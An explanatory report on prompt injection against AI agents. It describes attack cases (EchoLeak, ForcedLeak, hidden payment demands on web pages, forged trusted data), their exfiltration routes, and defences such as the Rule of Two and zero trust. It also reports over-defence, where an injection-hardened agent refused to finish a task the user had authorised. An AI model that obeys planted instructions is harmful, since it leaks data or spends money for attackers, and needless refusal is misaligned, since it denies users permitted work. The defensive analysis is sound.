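# How far an AI agent should trust its inputs in sandboxes, company networks and the open web

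## What does it mean for an AI agent to trust an input?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The tools might search the web, open files, read email or move money. Much of the text they return comes from sources other than the agent's user. Anyone who can write to one of these channels (a web page, a shared file, a mailbox, a message from another agent) can try to steer what the agent does next. Security researchers have studied this problem since 2022, mostly under the name prompt injection, and it has no complete solution.

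An AI agent cannot ignore everything except its user's own words, because its work consists largely of reading other things. But if it acted on everything it read, it would serve strangers as readily as its user. How far it should trust an input plausibly depends on where it is deployed. A sealed sandbox, a company's internal network and the open web differ in who can plant text there and in how much damage that text can do.

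### The agent loop

Consider an accounts assistant, a hypothetical agent in a company's finance office. An employee asks it to pay this month's supplier invoices. The assistant can read the company's internal ledger and a mailbox that outsiders can write to, open a supplier's website, and submit payments.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how such a loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The accounts assistant would run in much the same way:

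1. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools and the employee's request.
2. The software turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model generates further tokens in response.
3. Those tokens spell out either a final message to the user or a request to call a tool, for example to list the new invoices in the mailbox.
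4. If the model has requested a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so an email the assistant opens at the third step is still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the software has condensed the history. By the time the assistant submits a payment, the employee's request may be a small fraction of the text the model uses to choose the amount and account number.

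### One sequence of tokens

In Codex, every item of the initial prompt is labelled with a role. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Agents also use a tool role, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as marking outside content that the model should take into account but never obey. These labels are in the same stream of tokens as the rest of the prompt, and only training leads the model to respect them. Software outside the model can keep its own record of where data came from, but nothing inside the prompt enforces the difference between instructions and data.

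Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form field, and a careless program pastes it into a command of its own. Parameterised queries cured this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never run the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no place for such a barrier, because all a model does with its input is predict the next token. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully cure prompt injection. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, still saw no reliable way to enforce privileges between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content, as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection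 Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

Ye and colleagues measured how weakly role tags affect the role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from a model's internal activations, then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With all tags removed, the average was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, it was still 85%, and the average probability of being user text was only 2%. Style therefore outweighed the tags, which matters for security because attackers choose the style of their text, even though the software writes the tags. The gardening test covers one open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b,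 but the researchers found style overriding tags in other models too.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by supplying text that the model treats as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. The threat model in *AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes the two main forms by who is hostile. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while doing something else for that user. In David C's example, a candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it, and the model treats the line as if the recruiter had written it.

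Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Willison at first hoped for a defence equivalent to parameterised queries, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build one on the models of the time. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where instructions on a web page affected the model even when human visitors could not see them.

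### Authority and credibility

Saying that an agent "trusts" its mailbox can mean that the messages have authority, so they may direct what the agent does, or that they have credibility, so the agent may rely on them as statements of fact. An employee in the finance office has the authority to order payments but may be wrong about how many invoices are outstanding. The ledger is probably right about that number but has no authority over what the agent does.

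Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, separates following an input's instructions from believing its content. Claude should take instructions in all tool results, documents and search results "as information rather than as commands". How far Claude should believe an input depends on its source. It may reasonably rely on a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

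Each kind of trust can fail while the other holds. Researchers demonstrated a failure of authority in coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version in which a stranger posts an issue (a public request or bug report) in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. The assistant, working on behalf of an employee who can see both, handles the issue, fetches the private information and posts it where anyone can read it. The stranger need not have lied for this to happen, because the failure was that the assistant acted on a request the stranger had no right to make.

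Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, showed that chatbots can misjudge a source's credibility when he put a page on his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited him with this skill. A filter searching for hidden commands would not have caught the page, because it contained a false claim but no commands.

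*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) measured this second failure. In 60 invented scenarios, involving fake charities and bad health advice among other things, a search had returned a misleading document, and a research agent had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. The 19 models tested passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. Adding a critical note about the source lowered that range to between 0% and 50%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and each saw a single document and couldn't look anything up, so a current agent with a search tool might do better. Credibility can also fail without an attacker. The tools in *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) return well-formed, plausible but false results, like those a stale summary or a unit-conversion bug would produce.

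Some attacks forge the facts an agent uses to decide whom to believe. In an email record, the mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender writes the body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed that an attacker can write a body that the model misreads as containing another record, with a sender the agent has reason to trust. They count an instruction injection as successful when the model responds roughly as if the attacker's text were among its instructions, and a data injection as successful when it responds roughly as if that text were among the trusted fields. In a data injection, the agent continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data. The leading agent defences they tested protected against false instructions but not against false trusted data, so injected instructions succeeded at most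 0.7% of the time and injected data up to 50%.

However, an agent that refused every instruction arriving through a tool would refuse legitimate ones too. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a website may legitimately tell a customer to enter a code from their inbox. An invoice is itself a demand for payment. The accounts assistant should act on it because the employee asked it to pay invoices, and only within the limits of that request. The employee provides the authority to pay, while the invoice only supplies the details. Whether those details are correct is a matter of credibility, which the assistant can check against the ledger.

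### Sandbox, company network and open web

Three properties are enough to compare how dangerous environments are: who can write to the agent's inputs, what the agent can read, and what it can do. They follow Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for developers based on whether an agent processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or communicate externally. The first property determines how easily an attack can reach the agent. The other two limit the harm an attack can do, since, as Microsoft warns, an attacker with a prompt injection can do anything the agent could do for its user.

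| Environment | Who can write to the inputs | What the agent can read | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The people who set up the task | Only the material they supply | Run code and change files, with no effect outside |
| Company network | Mainly staff and internal systems, though outsiders can reach some of these too | Private records, mail and code | Change records, send messages, make payments |
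| Open web | Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment | Public pages, and whatever the user's logged-in accounts expose | Submit forms, contact any address, buy things |

Real systems may not fit these types exactly, and product names can mislead. The sandbox in Codex covers the shell tool that Codex provides, but tools that a user connects from other servers need their own protection. Meta describes a research assistant whose browser runs in a "restrictive sandbox" without the user's saved sessions. That agent can leak little private data, but it reads pages that anyone can write, so by the first property it belongs in the open-web category.

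The accounts assistant also spans more than one type. Staff write the ledger, but anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send messages to it, so real invoices arrive mixed with other mail. The supplier controls its website, as would an intruder who broke into it. Text from all three sources goes into the same prompt, and the assistant has a tool that moves money. A single level of trust for the whole task would be too strict for the ledger or too loose for the mailbox.

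### Measuring attacks and defences

Researchers usually measure an agent's resistance by the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, measured both without an attack (benign utility) and during one (utility under attack). Dhouib and colleagues use a formal version in which two separate checks examine the simulated world at the end of each trial, one for the user's request and one for the attacker's goal, so a trial can pass both or neither.

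An agent can achieve a low attack success rate by doing nothing. For example, payment fraud would never succeed against an accounts assistant that never paid anyone. The evaluation rules in *CounterSteer* (2026) therefore reject any defence that reaches a zero success rate by refusing to act. Utility alone is also misleading, because an agent that obeys every instruction can score very well until someone attacks it.

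Over-defence is the loss of utility caused when a defence blocks legitimate inputs or actions. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user authorised a password change and asked the agent to complete it without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and finished the job, but a version trained to resist injection stopped and asked the user for the code. Filters cause similar losses. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated tool results, false alarms from one detector cut the benign utility of GPT-4o, now a very outdated model, from 69.0% to 41.5%, according to a result cited in *The Price of Safety* (2026). One cause, according to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), is that defences respond to trigger words, topics and the position of a passage instead of to malicious intent.

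More recent AgentDojo results, in *CT0* (2026), show why attack success and task completion should be considered together. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 benign tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attacked trials. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4, but it also cut completed benign tasks from 23 to 13. Another guard did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed benign tasks. A fixed text-matching rule stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

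Different studies may also define a successful attack differently. *CounterSteer* distinguishes a looser definition, in which the agent performs the injected action, from a stricter one, in which it delivers the attacker's exact payload. Success rates also depend on the type of attacker. The *CT0* trials used two fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, would do at least as well.

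## What should decide how much trust an input gets?

Suppose the accounts assistant could use a supplier's web page to check an invoice. Whether it should do so depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the page is hostile
- s, the chance that a hostile page hijacks the agent
- L, the loss if that happens
- B, the value of using the page if it is benign

If the agent ignores the page, it gains and loses nothing. If it uses the page, it gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p × s. On average, the page is worth using only if

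(1 − p) × B > p × s × L

This assumes that a hostile page does neither good nor harm if it fails to hijack the agent. A hijack here can come from injected data as well as injected instructions.

### Comparing value with expected loss

The figures in the table below are all invented to show how the rule works, with B fixed at $5 and s at 0.02. Real values of p and s vary with the channel and the model.

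| Input | p | L | Expected loss (p × s × L) | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 0.001 | $100,000 | $2 | Yes |
| Web page | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $20 | No |
| Internal page | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $2 | Yes |
| Internal page | 0.0001 | $10,000,000 | $20 | No |

Only the product of p, s and L matters, so a tenfold increase in the possible loss cancels out a tenfold drop in the chance of hostility. The trust an input gets should therefore depend as much on what the agent can do as on where it is.

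A company usually has more control over L than over p. It can't make the open web safer, but it could have the assistant read web pages in a separate session without the payment tool. Suppose this reduces the value of a page from $5 to $3 and the possible loss from $1,000,000 to $10,000. The expected loss falls from $20 to $0.20, which is less than the page's value, so the page becomes worth reading. The company can therefore choose how much the agent may do after reading an input, as well as whether it reads the input.

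An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly recommends limiting losses with conventional software that checks each action before it takes effect. In its example, a procurement agent may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and a person must approve anything above $10,000. If a hijacked agent tries to approve a $1.2 million invoice, the software rejects the request. But the agent could still approve a series of $9,000 invoices, so L also depends on how many payments it can make.

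Designers who distrust every estimate of s can set it to 1 and so assume that any hostile page will hijack the agent. With B = $5 and p = 0.001, the agent may then read web pages only if it can lose no more than about $5,000.

### Repeated attempts

An s of 0.02 sounds low, but it is the chance for a single attempt. If an attacker makes k independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

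1 − (1 − s)^k

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that reduces the success rate to 0.2% lowers that chance to 18%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has an 86% chance. This matters most for channels like email, where attackers can easily try again. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) was suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. If 5% of attempts get through, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success.

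Real attempts may not be independent. If an agent reliably resists a particular message, sending it 100 times achieves nothing. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure and can do better than the formula predicts. An attack that works on one company's agent may also work on others that use the same model, which could cause many losses at once.

Rare attacks add up even without a persistent attacker. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 emails a month, with p = 0.001, s = 0.02, L = $100,000 and B = $5. In a year it reads about 120 hostile emails, and the chance that at least one hijacks it is about 91%. The emails are worth about $600,000 and the expected loss is $240,000, so on average the company gains by reading them. But a company that would go bankrupt after a single $100,000 loss shouldn't rely on that average.

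### Attackers go where trust is high

The rule treats p as a fixed property of a channel, but attackers choose where to plant their text. An attempt is worth making if the attacker's gain from a success, multiplied by s, exceeds its cost. With s = 0.02 and a cost of $5 per attempt, the attacker breaks even when a success is worth $250.

Trusted status can be cheap to get. O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. The researchers hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it also followed the hidden instructions, sending customer data to an outside server. Salesforce's controls let the data through because the server's domain was on a list of trusted destinations. The domain's registration had expired, and the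 researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

If the accounts assistant became less careful with internal pages because few had ever been hostile, those pages would become a better target and p would rise. A clean record shows only what p was under the old policy. O'Reilly also warns that each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer. The difficulty of writing to a channel is better evidence of a low p, because it still deters attackers after the policy changes.

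### Risk-adaptive access control

Security researchers weighed risk against benefit long before AI agents existed. In 2004, JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the system for classifying secret information. According to The Washington Times (2004), the panel found the system so unwieldy that military personnel often bypassed it.

Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the panel's alternative to the existing system. The government would first decide how much risk it could accept, for example how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing each year. These limits would have to be above zero, because every operation carries some risk. The government would then share more information until the risk reached that level, "but no higher".

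JASON's proposal limits the total risk, whereas the expected-loss rule considers each input separately. An agent could follow JASON's approach by keeping the sum of p × s × L over all its inputs within a fixed limit. It would get the most value within that limit by giving priority to the inputs with the most value per dollar of expected loss. A web page worth $5 with an expected loss of $2 passes the expected-loss rule, but the agent might have to leave it out if ten internal pages, each worth $5 with an expected loss of $0.20, would use up the same $2 of the limit.

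*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues at IBM, 2007) develops a similar idea into a detailed model. It defines risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage, which corresponds to p × s × L. Traditionally, people may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity and covers its subject categories. This in effect treats the chance of a leak as 0 for everyone who qualifies and 1 for everyone else.

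Cheng and colleagues replaced the two extremes with graded estimates. To estimate how likely a reader is to leak a document deliberately, they start with an index of temptation:

temptation = a^(d − u) / (m − d)

Here u is the reader's clearance level, d is the document's sensitivity level, and a is a constant greater than 1. m is the sensitivity level at which they think a machine should no longer make the decision. With the invented values a = 10 and m = 6, a level-3 reader has an index of 0.33 for a level-3 document and 5 for a level-4 document. An S-shaped curve converts the index into a probability, and a separate estimate covers accidental leaks.

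The system allows access if the estimated risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses it above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows access with precautions such as closer auditing, and it can count the excess risk against the reader's personal risk budget. An organisation can move both boundaries as conditions change. In one example, a brokerage gives staff wider access to sensitive information during a market crisis, because it would rather risk a leak than suffer huge trading losses.

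Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that all access-control decisions are guesses and that their model makes this explicit. The model's inputs may also be uncertain, so *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extends it to documents whose sensitivity is unclear or changes over time. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises another objection, that malicious users may do damage before any precautions take effect. This is a particular concern with agents, which can take many actions before anyone reads the audit log.

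Cheng and colleagues also designed the risk budget for people. Employees have a reason to use it carefully if their performance reviews depend on the results, but a hijacked agent is working for its attacker. The IBM prototype let only human readers exceed their normal clearance and held programs to fixed rules.

### Zero trust

In a traditional company network, a firewall keeps outsiders out, and people who have logged in can reach a broad range of systems. An intruder who gets past the firewall can move around with little resistance. Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder is already inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out its principles for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

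A traditional network is like an airport where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint counts as trusted. Under zero trust, the checkpoints move as close as possible to each database or service. The system evaluates each request before granting access, gives only the access the task requires, and doesn't treat permission to use one resource as permission to use another. A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.

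This seems to conflict with the table above, where an internal page passed because its p was ten times lower than a web page's. But a low average p can hide two very different situations. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder is in the network, and that an intruder would make 1% of internal pages hostile, while without one no pages would be. The average p is then 0.0001, as in the table, but during an intrusion it is 0.01. With L = $1,000,000, the expected loss from reading one page rises from $2 to $200, and it does so for every internal page at once. A page's location inside the network doesn't help the agent tell whether there is an intruder, but evidence about who edited the page, and from which device, might.

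JASON's approach and zero trust also have different defaults. JASON treats risk below the acceptable level as a missed opportunity to share information. Rose and colleagues want to limit access to the minimum each task needs, even if the organisation could tolerate more risk.

Rose and colleagues agree with Cheng and colleagues, however, that permission should vary with estimated risk. They object to trusting a request because of its location alone, but they allow location to count as evidence, along with the time of day and reports of current attacks. In one version of their method, the system combines such evidence into a score. If the score is below the threshold for the resource, the system refuses the request or reduces access, perhaps by letting the user read a file but not change it. The system can also consider recent behaviour, and may send an alert if someone in human resources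 who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day opens more than 100.

Zero trust was a response to remote workers, personal devices and cloud services, and it doesn't fully solve the problem of agents. A hijacked agent still has its own valid credentials, so an identity check won't expose it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore advises companies to check whom an agent is acting for and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds. Rose and colleagues also note that their principles don't apply directly to anonymous public services, because a company can't impose its policies on strangers. An agent on the open web has a similar problem because it often can't tell who wrote a page.

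*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a zero-trust design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Three of its four layers limit what a hijacked agent can do, which reduces L. The agents run in isolated containers, can contact only approved addresses, and never hold passwords or access keys. A separate program adds the keys to their requests. Before this change, a single agent's configuration file contained 12 keys. The fourth layer is meant to reduce s by labelling outside content as untrusted in the prompt, so unlike the others it depends on the model treating that content as untrusted.

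### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Estimating p, s and L for every input is impractical, so some developers use rules that need no numbers. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending the private data out, so Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely. Meta's Agents Rule of Two builds on the trifecta but broadens the third property to the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta advises giving an agent at most two of the three properties in a session unless a person approves its actions or there is another reliable check.

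Both rules are special cases of the expected-loss rule, in which p and L are either zero or too high to accept. If no attacker can write to the agent's inputs, p is zero. If the agent has no private data, or no way to send it out, L is zero for data theft. In each case the expected loss is zero, however easily an attacker could hijack the agent. If all three properties are present, the rules treat the expected loss as too high for any B to justify.

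There is a practical case for ignoring s. Willison lists 14 products in which this type of attack worked, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The companies fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, but usually by closing the route through which the data left rather than by making the model harder to fool.

The trifecta covers only data theft. If the accounts assistant pays a forged invoice, the company loses money even though no private data has leaked. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent can communicate externally, because loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough to send data out. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, raises the opposite concern, that the trifecta rules out more uses of agents than people appreciate. Bowley's examples of risky ingredients include invoices, supplier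 documents and emails from customers, which a finance office handles every day.

The Rule of Two does cover the forged invoice, because a payment changes something. It also lets designers choose which property to give up. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. These restrictions may not eliminate the risk, since an attacker could take over a trusted sender's account.

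Meta's first published diagram labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent with untrusted inputs and the ability to change things can do harm even without access to private data. For example, it might delete a shared project. Meta accepted the objection and revised the diagram. It also says in its guidance that the rule doesn't protect against less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. But if the answer contains an attacker's bank details and an employee sends money to that account, the loss could be as large as if the agent had made the payment itself.

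Both rules can also be too strict, because neither considers amounts. A shopping agent that knows a customer's clothing size, reads the open web and can spend a $20 gift card has all three properties. With the invented figures for a web page, the expected loss from the gift card is less than a tenth of a cent per page.

The accounts assistant needs all three properties to do its job, so under the Rule of Two an employee would have to approve its payments. If each approval takes several minutes, this may use up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save. Meta warns that users may also confirm requests blindly, in which case the company would lose that time and get little protection.

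## How hostile are sandboxes, company networks and the open web?

The expected-loss rule depends on p, the chance that an input is hostile. On the open web, researchers can estimate p by searching archived pages. Company mailboxes and sandboxes are private, so the public evidence about them consists mainly of individual cases. A case can show how an attack gets in and how much damage it can do, but it is little help in estimating how often agents will encounter one.

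### Injections on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 typical phrases, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and looked for them in each page and in the technical headers the server sends with it.

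The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted them, partly in groups, and kept only the passages that worked as instructions to an AI system, excluding, for example, tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. More than half of the pages with a match were harmless, so a filter that blocked every page containing one of the phrases would mostly block legitimate pages.

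About one page in 124,000 therefore contained a confirmed injection, which gives a p of 0.000008, compared with 0.001 in the previous section's invented example. With s = 0.02 and L = $1,000,000, the expected loss from reading a web page falls from $20 to $0.16, so a page worth $5 easily passes the test.

However, an agent reads the pages that a search engine or a link leads it to, not a random sample, and attackers can promote their pages in search results. If one search result in 1,000 were hostile, p would be back at 0.001 for an agent that relies on search, even if the rest of the web were clean. Khodayari and colleagues also describe their count as a lower bound. Their phrases miss disguised wording and most injections in other languages, and their software didn't look for text inside images. Common Crawl contains little material from social media or behind logins, and a hostile site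 could show its injection only to AI agents.

An agent that keeps to popular sites should encounter fewer injections. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, and injections were concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Job boards and shops were exceptions, with higher rates even among some popular sites.

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that people submit to platforms, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Comments and similar posts accounted for only 220 injections, on 127 pages. This is somewhat reassuring about strangers' comments on otherwise reputable sites, although the archive leaves out most of the social networks where people post them.

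Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) also compares about 15,300 injections with the 1.2 billion addresses. But 3,312 of those injections came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which the researchers had queried directly for the phrases. Those results are useful for studying what injections are like, but they shouldn't be included in an estimate of how common injections are.

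### Pranks, ranking tricks and theft

Most of these injections would do little damage to a company whose agent obeyed them. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all the injections they found, including those from Censys and Shodan, by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
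| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the agent's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website, business or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Many people who wrote these injections were defending their sites against AI systems. Some, for instance, tried to expose automated visitors by asking any AI filling in a form to include a particular word in its answer. Such an instruction could spoil an agent's work but wouldn't lead to theft.

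The 13 attempts to extract data were on ten pages. Even if all ten were in the Common Crawl sample, that would be one page in 120 million. Nine of the attempts sought only the developer's instructions to the model, and four sought other secrets. The disruptive group also included 157 injections with commands meant to cause damage, such as deleting files or database tables. A company shouldn't use the same p for all of these, because it would lose far more from a deleted database than from a nonsensical summary.

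*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) found a similar mixture. Google's researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injections. They then used Google's Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place, and people reviewed the results. They found pranks, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which lured them to a page that never finished loading. They found only a few attempts at data theft, and the example Google published was apparently a website author's experiment. Some sites contained instructions for an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these simple attacks were unlikely to succeed.

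Google also reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the number of cases, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes several web pages that try to make agents spend money. One contained a hidden instruction to send $5,000 to the attacker's PayPal account, and another pushed agents to buy running shoes. The group also found a fraudulent advertisement with 24 separate injections, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real advertising system.

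In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two more elaborate campaigns. In the first, the attacker published fake documentation for a Python library and filled the page with terms programmers might search for when an installation fails. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the normal way to fix an error, with links to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker also had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to persuade AI systems that the copy was the official site.

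Searching for known phrases could miss the $3 page, because an instruction to buy a licence may look like ordinary documentation, with no command to ignore anything. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that he suspected the attackers kept their demands between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Requiring a person to approve large payments wouldn't stop such a purchase, but allowing the agent to pay only registered suppliers would.

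### What security companies' counts can show

Reports from security companies are good evidence that an attack exists and of what the attacker wanted, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent will encounter one. Zscaler reported two campaigns without saying how many pages it had examined. Unit 42 reported that 14.2% of the injections it had detected aimed to destroy data and 6.2% aimed to make unauthorised payments, but it published neither the total number of injections nor the number of pages searched. Those percentages therefore don't show whether one page in a thousand was hostile or one in a billion.

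Different companies' counts can't be added up, because they may include the same attacks. For example, the running-shoe site is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten more injections found by the security company Forcepoint, with aims that included fraud and stealing access keys. These examples also come without a total to compare them with, so they don't show how common such attacks are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that identical templates on several domains pointed to organised tools.

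These counts also don't measure how many attacks succeeded. Unit 42 ranks an injection's severity by the harm its author apparently intended, so a hidden comment on a personal website can count as critical even if no agent has obeyed it. The cryptocurrency wallet in Zscaler's first campaign had received payments, but none matched the small sum the page requested. Some models did pay in Zscaler's own tests, but those results belong with the laboratory hijack rates in the next section.

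Check Point measured the share of observed prompts in which its software detected a malicious passage. For longer passages, this share rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1%. That is more than a thousand times the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found injections on web pages, although Check Point counted prompts rather than pages.

Several differences could explain the gap. A single prompt may contain many documents, and some attackers aim at particular companies. Check Point's figure may also include users' own attempts to manipulate a model, because the company inferred from the length of the passages that indirect injection was becoming more common and didn't trace where each passage came from. False alarms could also inflate the figure, since a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts will report a rate of about 1% even when there are no attacks.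 The trend may still be informative if the detector and the mix of customers stayed the same, but 1% isn't a usable value of p for an agent's next email or web page.

All these companies sell security products or AI services, and dramatic findings help to sell protection. Their individual cases are easier to check than their percentages, since other researchers can examine the pages. A company could get a more useful figure from its own records by dividing the number of confirmed injections in each input channel by the number of items its agents read there.

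### How outsiders get into company systems

No public study measures what share of a typical company's emails, documents or customer records contain injections. Researchers can't download a thousand companies' mailboxes the way they can download a web archive. But they have shown that an outsider can sometimes reach an internal agent without breaking in.

EchoLeak was one such attack. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, and it worked in four steps:

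1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

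The employee didn't have to click a link or even open the email. In *EchoLeak* (2025), Reddy and Gujral call this attack the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system of this type. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) warns that attacks on Google's office software may also need no direct input from the user.

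ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's Agentforce described in the previous section, worked in much the same way, except that the hostile text came in through a public enquiry form instead of the mailbox. In both attacks, the text stayed in a company system until an employee gave the agent a legitimate task. The agent then read the text in a session where it also had access to private data.

Both attacks also sent data out through an address that the company's software already trusted. ForcedLeak used the expired domain on Salesforce's list, and EchoLeak used a Microsoft service that the browser's rules allowed. Whoever maintains a list of trusted addresses therefore has to remove domains when their registration lapses and check whether any permitted service will forward data elsewhere.

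EchoLeak and ForcedLeak were researchers' demonstrations. The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was a real crime, and one of the company's own AI tools played a part in it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence of events from Binance's incident report:

- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
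- In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews for a post at a company that didn't exist, they asked him to download a coding test, which contained malware.
- On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
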